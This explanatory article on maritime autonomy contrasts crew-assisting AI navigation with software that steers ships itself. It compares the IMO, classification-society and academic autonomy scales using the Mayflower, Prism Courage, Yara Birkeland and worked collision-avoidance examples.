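# AI-lite vessels and full AI captains: how control of ships passes to AI in stages

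## Vessels run by people with AI support and vessels run by AI

Ships use artificial intelligence in two broad ways. On some, AI software monitors the sea through cameras and radar, warns the crew of hazards and may suggest a course, while an officer on the bridge navigates. These ships are informally called AI-lite vessels. On others, the software sets the course and speed, and people are absent, on call or supervising from shore. This software is informally called a full AI captain.

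Merchant ships are usually run by people with AI support. *Orca AI's Dor Raviv on AI-Assisted Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, March 2025) described crew-assistance systems as already in commercial use and fully autonomous navigation as still in testing. A year later, attendees at a seafarers' conference in Ireland heard that autonomous vessels were operating in European and Middle Eastern waters but that human oversight remained critical, according to *AI Already Driving Uncrewed Vessels* (Afloat, 2026).

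### Command, the watch and the collision rules

The master, or captain, commands the ship. No master can be on the bridge around the clock, so officers take turns keeping watch. The officer of the watch keeps a lookout by sight and hearing, tracks the ship's position on the chart, and checks the radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio. The officer uses this information to judge whether another vessel is coming too close, changes course or speed if it is, and calls the master when in doubt.

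The officer must then follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout and a safe speed, and they assign a role to each ship in a pair. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on her starboard (right-hand) side gives way, turning early and far enough for the other to notice. The other vessel "stands on", holding her course and speed. She may manoeuvre if the give-way vessel is plainly failing to act, and she must do so once the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. A ship that overtakes keeps clear of the ship ahead. A power-driven ship also normally gives way to a sailing vessel or a boat engaged in fishing.

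These rules leave a good deal to judgement, which is an immediate problem for programmers. Don Scott led the software work on the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre uncrewed research trimaran that the marine research charity ProMare built with IBM. In an interview with Cuomo (2021), he pointed out that the COLREGs deal with two ships at a time, while a harbour may hold dozens. His favourite example of vagueness was the overtaking rule, under which a ship may not return to its old course until it has passed and is clear of the other. Scott takes "clear" to mean whenever the other captain feels safe. His team had to ask experienced mariners how they interpreted such terms, write the answers as explicit rules, and then check with the mariners that the written rules matched what they had meant.

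### Automated, autonomous and uncrewed

People often use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, distinguished them in a 2018 conference paper, printed in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. He defined automation as the ability of a control system to carry out functions that people have commonly done. Autonomy is the ability of a ship and its support systems, aboard and ashore, to operate as a whole with some degree of independence from human operators. Automation is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient.

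An autopilot can hold a heading without help, but a person still has to look out for other ships because it won't avoid them. Brett Phaneuf, who directed the Mayflower project, made this point jokingly on Smart Talks with IBM, a 2022 podcast that IBM paid for. He said that if he had only wanted to cross the Atlantic, he could have filled an old fishing boat with diesel and fitted a cheap autopilot, and it would probably have arrived. He wanted instead a ship that could take a goal, such as reaching Plymouth, and work out how to achieve it without hitting anything.

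Rødseth also notes that a thermostat is arguably fully autonomous, because it keeps a room at a constant temperature with no human involvement, yet its task is trivial. One could say the same of an autopilot that holds a heading. The word "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless the task is named too, and for a ship the task that matters is navigating safely among other vessels.

Whether a ship carries a crew is separate from who or what controls it. GAO's *Commercial Autonomous Ships* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that a fully autonomous ship may carry a crew and a remotely operated one may carry none. Britannia P&I, a ship insurer, describes ten cargo ships named River Drone, each 106 metres long, on which an operator in a shore centre handles the navigation, locks and mooring while the captain and crew stay aboard as advisers.

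In *An autonomous Mayflower aims to prove A.I.'s captain skills*, Kahn (2021) describes watching one ship pass through several of these conditions in a single afternoon. In Plymouth Harbour, England, an engineer on a nearby cabin cruiser steered the uncrewed Mayflower with a games console controller. Local officials required both the remote steering and a slack line between the two boats. Outside the harbour, the team released the line, the engineer pressed a key, and the ship ran under automation between preprogrammed waypoints at 6.8 knots.

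### Two tests

Asking two questions about the navigation itself helps to classify a vessel, since neither the presence of a crew nor the amount of automation determines its class.

One difference between the two kinds of vessel is what happens when nobody intervenes. On an AI-lite vessel, the software can warn and recommend, but the ship carries on as before unless the officer acts. A full AI captain controls the rudder and engine itself, so its choices take effect unless a person intervenes.

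The other difference is who is responsible for catching failures. On an AI-lite vessel, it is the officer of the watch, who is looking at the same water and should notice if the software has missed a boat. Under a full AI captain, nobody continuously keeps watch alongside the machine. The safeguards are other software or a person on call, who may be far away.

### A crossing, step by step

Suppose ship A is heading north at 12 knots and ship B is heading west at the same speed, each six nautical miles from the point where their tracks meet. They are about 8.5 miles apart and will collide in 30 minutes. From A's bridge, B stays 45 degrees off the starboard bow as the distance shrinks. A steady bearing with a falling range is the classic sign of a collision course. Because B is on A's starboard side, A must give way.

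On an AI-lite vessel, the software detects B from radar, AIS and camera data, calculates that the two ships will pass at a distance of roughly zero, and sounds an alarm. It may then recommend a turn of 30 degrees to starboard. The officer looks at B through binoculars, checks that the turn will not take A towards a third vessel, and orders it. If A turns with 15 minutes remaining, it passes behind B and comes no closer than about 1.1 miles. The officer returns A to its original course once B is clear. If the officer were asleep, the alarm would keep sounding but A would not turn.

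If ship A has a full AI captain built like the Mayflower's, it can make the turn without human action. Scott says in Cuomo's interview that such a system takes in six camera streams, AIS, radar, water depth, weather reports and charts. Software merges these into a "hazard map" that marks which areas of sea are safe. Image-recognition models, which according to IBM's *Sea change* learned from more than a million nautical pictures, classify B as a ship under power, and the class determines which rule applies. A rule engine called Operational Decision Manager, which IBM sells to financial firms for work such as approving loans, then applies the crossing rule and records the reasons for the decision. The steering system carries out the turn, and a "Decision Report" goes ashore. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Marine AI Develops Artificial Intelligence Solutions for USVs* (2021) explains that the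 report by default contains only the data relevant to that decision, because satellite links have limited bandwidth. The system's makers said on Smart Talks with IBM that if the software finds no safe answer, it can message a person for instructions.

AI-lite vessels and full AI captains have much in common. Scott told Cuomo that the Mayflower's AI captain has to "recommend a safe course and speed", which is also what an AI adviser to a crew does. The difference is that on an AI-lite vessel the recommendation goes to an officer, while a full AI captain sends it directly to the rudder.

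On the afternoon that Kahn describes, the Mayflower team tested a crossing in which control went to neither people nor the AI captain. A cabin cruiser pulled ahead and cut across the ship's path. The authorities did not allow full autonomy so close to land, so the Mayflower held her course while staff in a building on the wharf could see on their screens what the AI captain would have done. The software completed every step except acting on its decision. By the first test for an AI captain, the vessel did not have one that afternoon, because without intervention she would have followed her waypoints.

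### Where the tests disagree

For some ships the two tests give different answers. In June 2022 the Prism Courage crossed half the Pacific "while not under command of a human captain", according to Ocean Navigator's *AI ships could present challenge to voyagers*. That phrase is too strong, because the magazine's photograph shows the captain and crew on the bridge, watching the AI navigation system, HiNAS, at work. If HiNAS was steering, as the article implies, it made the decisions whenever nobody intervened, which makes it a full AI captain on the first test. But a trained crew stood by to catch a failure, so the ship looks AI-lite on the second.

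The Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian electric container ship, is harder to place. An official of the company that owns her told GAO that she is autonomous and controlled from a centre ashore, and that three crew members who can take over stay aboard to satisfy Norwegian crewing rules. The crew had numbered five, and the company hoped to reduce it to two. The second test has a fairly clear answer, since the people aboard are there to catch a failure. The first is unclear, because "autonomous" suggests that the ship's system makes the decisions, while "controlled from shore" suggests that people do. Answering it would require knowing which decisions the shore staff make.

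A description of a ship needs the answers to both tests, because either one alone can be misleading. According to GAO, the IMO's position is that every autonomous ship should have a human who is in control or can take control when necessary. If all operators comply, a person will always have some role in catching failures, so under the second test alone hardly any commercial vessel would count as having a full AI captain. The first test alone would count too many, because it puts the closely watched Prism Courage in the same class as an unattended craft in mid-ocean.

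A description of how a vessel is controlled should also explain how mistakes are caught, because this is done in several ways. On the Mayflower, software does part of it. IBM mentions a "Safety Manager" function that backs up the AI captain's decisions. SINTEF describes one crew on a shore bridge monitoring several ships and receiving an alert when one of them has a problem. If several ships have trouble at the same time, responsibility passes to another shore crew. An officer who is already looking out of the window and a shore crew that first has to call up the right screens are both "a person who can take control", but they start with very different knowledge of the situation.

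### Where the labels come from

"AI Captain" began as a nickname. According to IBM, Phaneuf had grown up watching the company develop its Watson system, and he told his chief technology officer that he needed a "Captain Watson" to take the ship across the sea. In IBM's later account, *How AI automation is making a first-of-its-kind crewless transoceanic ship possible*, the team gave the name "AI Captain" to the ship's "brain", the software that detects hazards, processes the data and decides how to navigate. In March 2020, AIwire (2020) reported a plan for the AI captain to steer a crewed vessel, the Plymouth Quest, before any fully autonomous tests, so the name did not at first imply a ship without a crew.

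The same publicity contrasted the Mayflower with her competitors. AIwire quotes Scott as arguing that many of today's autonomous ships "are really just automated" and rely heavily on human operators to override them. The claim has some merit and matches Rødseth's distinction, but it came from a project with a product to promote. IBM also quotes Scott on the aim of a vessel that "learns and adapts independently". But he told Cuomo that the image-recognition models stay fixed during a passage, and that the team does not retrain them at sea because it does not want new behaviour to appear there. He also said the collision rules are deterministic, so the same inputs give the same decision. The word "captain" suggests a mariner who gains experience, but the Mayflower's software did not learn during the crossing.

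The term "AI-lite", by contrast, does not appear in the interview with Scott, and no published use of it for ships has been found. Neither "AI-lite" nor "full AI captain" is an official term. Regulators use numbered degrees of autonomy instead.

### One company's software in both classes

Marine AI, a Plymouth company that Phaneuf also ran, wrote the core of the Mayflower's software and then sold related products for crewed and uncrewed ships. In March 2021 its managing director told Ball (2021) that Guardian Vision, which detects and classifies hazards, was the "first stage" of a modular system that could grow to meet higher levels of autonomy. Guardian Autonomy, the package on the Mayflower, was at the upper end of that system and sets course and speed for vessels with nobody aboard.

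By November of that year the range had four members: Vision, Manned, Unmanned and Port. *New AI-Powered Smart Shipping Solutions* (Ball, 2021) describes Guardian Manned as giving a crew the "foresight" of an onboard AI captain, so that the crew can judge a risk and choose the safest response. That is almost by definition an AI-lite product. Yet the same announcement also credits the technology with "crucial split-second decisions" and with carrying out critical manoeuvres, such as rerouting around bad weather. A buyer could not tell from this text who decides if the officer does nothing, which is the only question in the first test.

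Navtech's *Marine AI enhances safety and accuracy* (2024), a case study by a radar supplier, explains that Guardian Autonomy, the crewless product, takes weather, current and AIS data from Guardian Manned, the crewed one, adds local sensors, computer vision and modelling, and uses all of these to decide on course, speed and direction. In that sense, Guardian Autonomy is Guardian Manned with more sensing and with authority over the helm. These accounts all come from the company, its partners or a trade press that repeats their announcements, so they are good evidence of how Marine AI divided its product range but poor evidence of how well the products worked.

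XOCEAN, which surveys the seabed for offshore wind farms and other industries, was an early customer for Guardian Vision and put it on uncrewed vessels. Workboat365 reports that the software analyses the camera feeds on board and sends the type and position of each hazard to the vessel's control system and to a remote pilot, which saves the cost of transmitting full video. These vessels are AI-lite to the extent that the pilot ashore makes the decisions, so they do not fit the division by crew.

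Marine AI has since brought its products under a single name, GuardianAI. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Marine AI* lists it as suitable for crewed, "lean-crewed" and fully uncrewed operation. In Warrior Maven's *British Royal Navy Accelerates AI Warfare Autonomy Integration*, the company's technical lead calls it a safety net that helps crews make better and faster decisions. The article says the system already runs on uncrewed craft such as the Oceanus12. On a crewed ship, then, the software is also there to notice what a tired officer has missed.

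## The numbered scales of ship autonomy

Regulators and classification societies (which set technical standards for ships and survey them) describe autonomy with numbered scales. Most run from human control to full automation. The scales have four to ten steps, and the same number can mean different things on different scales.

### The ten levels of 1978

Many of these scales borrow from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1978, in a report on undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. It has ten levels, which describe how a person and a computer share a decision. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (2020) paraphrases the first seven. Take the crossing described earlier, in which ship A must turn to avoid ship B. In the form that later authors usually quote, the levels are then:

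1. The officer decides and acts without help from the computer.
2. The computer lists the possible actions, such as turning, slowing or stopping.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one action, a turn of 30 degrees to starboard.
5. The computer makes the turn if the officer approves.
6. The computer makes the turn after a set time unless the officer refuses.
7. The computer makes the turn and then informs the officer.
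8. The computer makes the turn and informs the officer only if asked.
9. The computer makes the turn and informs the officer only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) describes this level as needing no human input or approval.

Different steps on the scale change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer does more of the choosing, but the officer still acts. At level 5 the computer steers the ship if the officer approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the officer objects. From level 7 to level 9 the computer does the same work, but the officer hears less about it at each level.

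Researchers disagree about where on this scale control passes from a person to the AI. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) puts the change between levels 6 and 7, because a person who can still veto an action is in control of it. The change falls between levels 5 and 6 if control is judged by what happens when nobody intervenes. If the officer on ship A is asleep, the ship holds its course at level 5 and turns at level 6.

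Level 6 is therefore a borderline case, and how much control the officer has depends largely on the length of the delay. An officer on the bridge with two minutes to refuse a turn has a real veto, but if the officer is in the mess room and has ten seconds, the ship is in practice at level 7.

### The IMO's four degrees

The IMO's scale came out of a review of its own treaties. Most of its rules assume that a ship has a crew, and the organisation wanted to know which of them would obstruct ships with less human control. Its Maritime Safety Committee agreed a framework for this "regulatory scoping exercise" at its 99th session, from 16 to 25 May 2018 (IMO, 2018). The framework defined a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction, and set out four provisional degrees of autonomy.

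The committee approved the final framework and method that December. In February 2021 the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) was still sending the committee comments on the degrees and on the terminology, in a submission numbered MSC 103/5. The IMO published the refined definitions with the results of the review in June 2021, in a circular numbered MSC.1/Circ.1638. They are:

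- **Degree one, a ship with automated processes and decision support.** Seafarers aboard operate and control the ship's systems. Some operations may be automated and may at times run unsupervised, but seafarers aboard stand ready to take control.
- **Degree two, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.** People at another location control and operate the ship. Seafarers are available aboard to take control and to operate its systems.
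- **Degree three, a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.** People at another location control and operate the ship, and no seafarers are aboard.
- **Degree four, a fully autonomous ship.** The ship's operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself.

In its 2018 release, carried by PortNews, the IMO described the degrees in the first version of the scale as organised "non-hierarchically" and noted that a ship may operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. Later users of the scale have often omitted that the degrees are non-hierarchical.

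The middle degrees depend little on AI, as some vessels described earlier show. The River Drone cargo ships are at degree two because an operator ashore navigates them with the crew still aboard. The Mayflower fitted the description of degree three while an engineer on a nearby boat steered her through Plymouth Harbour without help from her AI captain.

### The Norwegian levels

The classification society Lloyd's Register had issued levels of ship autonomy by February 2017. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships, a network of companies, research institutes and public bodies, published its definitions for merchant ships that October. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) calls the Norwegian definitions the first classification of autonomy for the maritime sector, but the Lloyd's Register levels are older.

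The forum's four levels are decision support, automatic, constrained autonomous and fully autonomous. An automatic ship can carry out a set procedure, such as berthing, while an operator deals with anything unexpected. A constrained autonomous ship can solve problems itself, but only within limits that people set beforehand.

The forum classified crewing separately. One kind of ship always has someone on the bridge. On another, the crew can leave the bridge empty for limited periods, for example in open sea and good weather, as long as they stay aboard and within call.

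The following year two SINTEF Ocean researchers who had written the forum's definitions, Rødseth and Håvard Nordahl, revised the scheme with a colleague, Åsa Hoem. Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, in *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships*, borrowed from the driving-automation levels for cars and arrived at five types:

- **Operator controlled:** a crew aboard or ashore always operates the ship, perhaps with decision support or an autopilot. Most ships were of this type in 2018.
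- **Automatic:** the ship performs a specific function by itself, such as holding its position over a point on the seabed. An operator must be present to handle anything outside that function.
- **Partly and constrained autonomous:** the ship performs certain tasks by itself, such as crossing a sea area with little traffic, and alerts an operator when it reaches a programmed limit.
- **Constrained autonomous:** the ship does this in all the conditions for which its designers built it.
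- **Fully autonomous:** the ship handles all its tasks without people, which it must do if no shore centre supports it.

Suppose the owner sets a limit of one mile on how far a ship may leave its planned track. The ship can pass a fishing fleet unaided if doing so safely takes half a mile, but must call an operator if it takes two. The researchers favoured such limits partly because they make the ship's behaviour more predictable. Limits also protect against hostile vessels that stage false collision threats to push a ship off course.

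The revised scheme still treats crewing separately from the five types. A ship's control positions can be continuously staffed, periodically unstaffed or never staffed. The ship may have no shore centre, one that steers it by remote control, or one that supervises several ships and steps in when one raises an alert. With the five types, these options make 45 combinations, and Rødseth and colleagues mark nine as impossible. For example, an operator-controlled ship with nobody aboard and no shore centre would have no operator.

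### Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas

Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, defines seven levels of autonomy, from AL0 to AL6. At AL0 a person makes all the decisions. At AL1 a support tool can present options using data from the ship, and at AL2 it can also use data from elsewhere. AL3 keeps a person actively "in the loop". At AL4 the system decides and acts under supervision, and a person can override decisions that have serious consequences. People rarely supervise the system at AL5 and never do at AL6.

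The *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), which DNV GL wrote for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), notes that these levels cover the operator's location as well as the division of work. Lloyd's Register accepts that a complex system can combine parts at different levels.

Bureau Veritas, a French society, uses separate scales for automation and for control. Its guidelines first appeared in December 2017, and Bureau Veritas' *NI641 Guidelines for autonomous shipping* (2019) lists the revised edition of October 2019. The degree of automation, in the words of Bureau Veritas' *Different Degrees of Automation* (2024), is the degree of "decision making (authority)" that a person defers to the system. It has five steps:

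- **A0, human operated.** The system can gather information but cannot analyse it. People aboard make every decision.
- **A1, human directed.** The system also analyses the information and suggests actions. People, aboard or ashore, decide and act.
- **A2, human delegated.** The system decides and prepares to act, then waits for a person to confirm. The person can reject its decision.
- **A3, human supervised.** The system acts without waiting for confirmation. It always informs a person, who can take control at any time.
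- **A4, full automation.** In defined conditions the system acts without supervision, and it informs people only in an emergency. They can still take control.

On ship A, an A2 system would work out the turn to starboard but hold the ship's course until the officer pressed a button. An A3 system would turn and show the officer that it had done so. A4, the top of this scale, is below Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 because people can always take control.

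The step from A2 to A3 matters most, and Bureau Veritas's own staff have not always described it the same way. *Autonomous Shipping and Cybersecurity*, by three of the society's engineers (Pancorbo Crespo, Guerrero Gómez and González Arias, 2019), includes a table based on the 2017 edition in which a level 3 system "awaits confirmation" and only a level 4 system does not. That would move the handover up one level and leave little difference between levels 2 and 3. It may be a slip, since the same table calls level 3 "human supervised", as the 2019 edition does. The paper also counts levels 2 to 4 as autonomous, whereas the 2019 edition uses that word only for the highest degree.

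The degree of control describes where people are and how closely they attend to the system. It has four levels for people aboard, DC0 to DC3, and four for people at a remote centre, RC0 to RC3. At level 3, someone actively monitors and controls the system at all times. At level 2, someone stays at the control station but may look away for short periods. At level 1, people are available to respond to an alarm but may be elsewhere, and at level 0 nobody is available. Bureau Veritas' *Different Degrees of Control* (2024) presents the two sets of levels as a way to describe how control moves gradually from the bridge to a remote centre.

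These scales roughly match the two tests in the previous section. The degree of automation shows what happens when nobody intervenes, because the system acts by itself from A3 upwards. The degree of control shows who can catch a failure. If HiNAS was steering the Prism Courage while a crew on the bridge watched it, she was A3 and DC3. The Mayflower in mid-ocean was at least A3 but DC0, a difference in control that a single number would not show.

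### Where each scale moves the decision

The table below sorts the steps by whether a person or the system decides how to navigate when nobody intervenes. It includes a five-step scale for individual ship functions that the classification society DNV GL (now DNV) published in 2018. On that scale, M means manual, DS decision support, DSE decision support in which the system acts after a person acknowledges it, SC self-controlled, and A autonomous.

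| Scale | A person decides (AI-lite) | Where the decision moves | The system decides (full AI captain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Levels 1–5 | Between 5 and 6, or between 6 and 7 for Rødseth and Wennersberg | Levels 6–10 |
| Lloyd's Register, 2017 | AL0–AL2, probably AL3 | Between AL3 and AL4 | AL4–AL6 |
| Norwegian forum, 2017 | Decision support, automatic | Between automatic and constrained autonomous | Constrained autonomous, fully autonomous |
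| Rødseth and colleagues, 2018 | Operator controlled, automatic | Between automatic and partly and constrained autonomous | Partly and constrained, constrained, and fully autonomous |
| DNV GL, 2018 | M, DS, DSE | Between DSE and SC | SC, A |
| Bureau Veritas, automation, 2019 | A0–A2 | Between A2 and A3 | A3, A4 |
| Bureau Veritas, control, 2019 | Not shown | No such point | Not shown |
| IMO, 2018 and 2021 | Usually degree one; degrees two and three if a person ashore steers | No single point | Degree four; the other degrees if software makes the decisions |

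All of these scales except the IMO's degrees and Bureau Veritas's control scale include a step at which the system no longer needs a person's approval before it acts. A ship has a full AI captain from that step upward, not only at the top of the scale.

The same number means different things on different scales. A ship "at level 3" could have a computer that narrows down the officer's options (Sheridan and Verplank), a person actively in the loop (Lloyd's Register), software that turns the ship without being asked (Bureau Veritas), or nobody aboard and an operator ashore (the IMO). The letters can mislead too. *Review of Explainable Decision Support* labels the IMO's degrees A1 to A4, so its A2 is a remotely controlled ship with a crew aboard, while Bureau Veritas's A2 is a system that waits for confirmation.

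Phrases cause the same confusion as numbers. Engineers often describe a person who must approve each action as "in the loop" and a person who only supervises as "on the loop". Lloyd's Register follows this usage, but DNV GL's 2018 definitions apply "human in the loop" both to DSE, where the system needs an acknowledgement, and to SC, where it does not. A buyer told that a product keeps a human in the loop would still have to ask whether the system waits for that person's acknowledgement before acting.

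### One ship under three scales

On a hypothetical cargo ship, officers steer in and out of port, and software sets the course and speed and avoids other vessels in open sea. The crew are aboard and can be called, but the bridge may be empty at night. An operator ashore watches this ship and several others, sees each decision as the software makes it, and can take over if the software raises an alert.

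Under the IMO's scheme, degree one is the closest fit for the ship in open sea, because seafarers are aboard and ready to take control, and the definition allows some operations to run unsupervised. Degree four could also apply, since its definition requires only that the software make decisions and determine actions by itself. *Learning to Swim*, an article on how a ship's operating conditions determine its grade of autonomy, avoids the overlap by taking "fully autonomous" to mean that no crew is aboard and no remote centre controls the ship, neither of which the IMO's definition requires. If the operator ashore takes the helm, the ship moves to degree two.

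On Bureau Veritas's scales, the ship's automation rates A3 because the software acts without waiting for approval but keeps people informed. The crew's direct control rates DC1 because they can respond to an alarm but may not be on the bridge. Remote control by the operator ashore rates at least RC1, and higher if someone is always at the control station.

Under Rødseth and colleagues' scheme, the ship is "partly" autonomous because its software handles the open sea but not the harbour. Its autonomy is also "constrained" if the software works within set limits. The bridge is periodically unstaffed, and the shore centre has a supervisory role.

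All three descriptions are accurate. They differ because the IMO's degrees depend first on where the people are, Bureau Veritas's automation scale on whether the software needs human approval, and the Norwegian scheme on how much of the voyage the software can handle.

If the crew go ashore and the software stays the same, the ship moves from degree one to degree four, or to degree three if the operator ashore takes control. On Bureau Veritas's scales, the ship stays at A3 and only its level of direct control falls, from DC1 to DC0.

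Now suppose that the crew stay aboard and the owner removes the software, so that the operator ashore steers the ship by watching camera images. Under the IMO's scheme the ship goes up from degree one to degree two, even though the AI is gone. Under Bureau Veritas's it falls from A3 to A1 or lower, because a person makes every decision.

This last case also shows a gap in Bureau Veritas's automation scale. A0 assumes that the people in charge are aboard, and A1 assumes that the system analyses information and suggests actions, so a ship steered from shore without such help fits neither level exactly. This scale, too, therefore depends partly on where the people in charge are.

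### Two questions in one number

These cases lead to the main criticism of the IMO's degrees, which is that they use one number for both where the people are and who makes the decisions. Degrees two and three specify where the people are but not how much the software does. Degree four means the software makes the decisions, whether or not anyone is aboard. A ship at degree three may use less AI than a ship at degree one, so the degrees cannot rank ships by how much control AI has.

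Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that the definition of autonomy should not include where operators are located, because moving people ashore changes only how long they may need to respond when the automation can no longer handle the situation. That seems right for the navigating decision. But response time can still determine whether an arrangement is safe, so a full description needs to include the operators' location separately from the autonomy number.

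They also have a more radical objection, which applies to nearly every scale in the table. They argue that autonomy has no levels, because people either can or cannot trust the automation to control a process in given conditions without anyone attending to it. Their example is an autopilot that does the same thing in three situations. In an empty stretch of sea it is autonomous, because the operator knows there is nothing to hit. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because someone has to keep checking that it is still safe. If the owner connects it to a radar that gives enough warning of danger, it becomes autonomous again until the alarm sounds.

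On this view, Sheridan and Verplank's levels 1 to 6 are ways for a person to exercise control, from working the levers directly to vetoing a proposal, rather than levels of autonomy. ISO/TS 23860, the International Organization for Standardization's 2022 vocabulary for autonomous ships, calls such arrangements "operator control modes" and reduces them to four: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. The Prism Courage, whose crew watched the system, would probably not count as autonomous.

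This is a change from Rødseth's earlier position. In 2018 he and his colleagues described automation and autonomy as regions on a continuum and proposed five types. The newer paper also brings back some of what it rejects, by dividing operation into four modes. In the first three, the operator controls the ship alone, controls it with automation that needs continuous attention, or leaves it to automation that will give enough warning. The fourth is full autonomy. Rødseth and Wennersberg concede that one could claim there is nothing fundamentally new in their definitions. But the definitions state more clearly when the operator may stop watching, which a number such as AL4 does not indicate.

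The report for EMSA summarises a dispute over the usefulness of levels among researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines. Critics hold that levels ignore the complexity of the surroundings, which makes predictions based on them unreliable. Supporters answer that levels give designers and their clients a common way to discuss design choices, and help to show how each choice affects people's performance and awareness. Both sides agree that the idea needs to become more practical. The report's own method records who performs each function and whether anyone else supports or supervises it, without using levels.

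Another problem with most scales is that few ships are likely to reach the top step. Rødseth and Wennersberg give several reasons. Someone must give a ship its task, and may change it during the voyage. The law will probably require a captain somewhere with some control over the ship. Owners are unlikely to leave such an expensive asset unsupervised. Parts eventually fail, and recovering from a failure will usually take people. Once a shore centre exists, leaving the hardest situations to its staff is also often cheaper than building software to handle them all.

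Rødseth and colleagues had already considered full autonomy unlikely except for small craft and closely controlled areas. Pancorbo Crespo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that completely autonomous large ships still seemed "a utopia", though they expected technology to make them possible. If both groups are right, most of the ships that differ in interesting ways will fall in the middle of the scales, where the definitions overlap most.

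### The case for the IMO's degrees

The reply to the main criticism is that the IMO made its degrees to sort existing rules, not to rate ships. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept that this was the purpose. Under the method set out in IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 100th session, 3-7 December 2018* (2018), reviewers went through each treaty on safety and security and noted, for each degree, which provisions would prevent autonomous ships from operating, which could stay as they were and which needed amendment or did not apply. They then considered how best to deal with the problems, taking account of technology, operations and the people involved.

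Whether people are aboard matters for that job. Pancorbo Crespo and colleagues point out that the rules of the time assumed a crew aboard. The international code on safety management, for example, requires a channel of communication between the company and the people on the ship. This requirement makes sense at degree two, but at degree three there is nobody on the ship to communicate with, even if the same operator steers both ships from the same chair. A scale that measured only the software's authority would not show this difference.

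The defence is good for degrees one to three but weaker for degree four, which does not indicate whether the ship carries a crew. A reviewer deciding whether a rule on crew training applied to a degree four ship would first have to assume whether the ship had a crew.

The degrees also appear outside the review. *An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships* (2022) presents them as four "levels", and *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* treats them as one of the scales that run from manual control up to full automation. The 2018 text disclaimed that ranking. The IMO itself kept using the degrees at the end of the review, when it suggested a future code that would be "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". The degrees' original purpose explains their form, but it does not justify using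 them to compare how much AI two ships have.

Several later schemes separate the two questions. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, a 2018 conference paper, proposed describing a ship by the complexity of its operation, its degree of automation and the presence of operators. An annex to ISO/TS 23860 relates degrees of automation to degrees of human control. DNV introduced new labels for autonomous and remotely operated ships in December 2024, and its *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes them as based on the location of control, the degree of human involvement and the independence of the system.

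DNV's labels combine a category with the location of control. According to The Mover's *DNV launches class notations for autonomous shipping* (2025), the categories are remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, and control may be on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two. The article adds that these definitions followed the plans for the IMO's code on autonomous ships, which was still a draft at the time.

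Even here the separation is incomplete, because "remote control" is one of the categories although location has its own label. An operator ashore who steers with the help of an AI adviser seems to fit both remote control and decision support. To place such a ship on the AI-lite side, a reader would still need to know that the adviser cannot move the rudder.

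## Dividing control by task, sea area and time to respond

A single autonomy number for a whole ship is misleading because the crew do many jobs, and software can take over some of them long before others. Software that keeps a good lookout may be unable to bring the ship alongside a quay. It may also work in open sea, where there are few other vessels and room to turn, but not in a strait full of ferries and fishing boats.

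Rødseth and Wennersberg write that fire protection may have to work without human help for the whole voyage, while navigation can do so only where the anti-collision system gives people enough warning. Many ships already divide control this way. In his 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's proceedings, Rødseth notes that engine rooms are often empty for periods while the bridge crew monitors them.

### Four stages of a task

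Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the ten-level scale of 1978, later helped produce a model that divides up the work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They thought this choice was important because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

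The model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Parasuraman and colleagues allow each stage to be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the crossing described earlier, the stages are detecting ship B, calculating that the two ships will pass too close, choosing to turn to starboard, and moving the rudder. On an AI-lite vessel, the officer handles the third stage.

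The stages can be automated in a different order. An ordinary autopilot automates the last stage, steering, but none of the first three. Bureau Veritas's automation scale has no separate step for a ship with only an autopilot, because its steps follow the stages in sequence.

### One ship, task by task

The table below illustrates how the four stages could apply to the hypothetical cargo ship from the previous section, with its crew aboard. Navigation has two rows because the division of work changes with the sea area.

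| Task | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open sea | Software, from radar, cameras and AIS | Software | Software, within set limits | Software |
| Navigation, strait | Software and officer | Software warns, officer checks | Officer | Officer, with the autopilot or a helmsman |
| Machinery | Sensors | Software finds most faults, engineer the rest | Software for routine changes, engineer for repairs | Software starts a spare generator, engineer repairs the broken one |
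| Berthing | Distance sensors, and crew at bow and stern | Master | Master | Master controls engine and thrusters, crew handle the ropes |
| Emergencies, such as a fire | Smoke and heat detectors | Software locates the alarm, crew confirm the fire | Master | Crew, though software may shut fire doors |

This ship has a full AI captain in open sea and is AI-lite in the strait, judged by what happens when nobody intervenes. The same software does much of the lookout in both places, but the officer takes over deciding and acting at the entrance to the strait.

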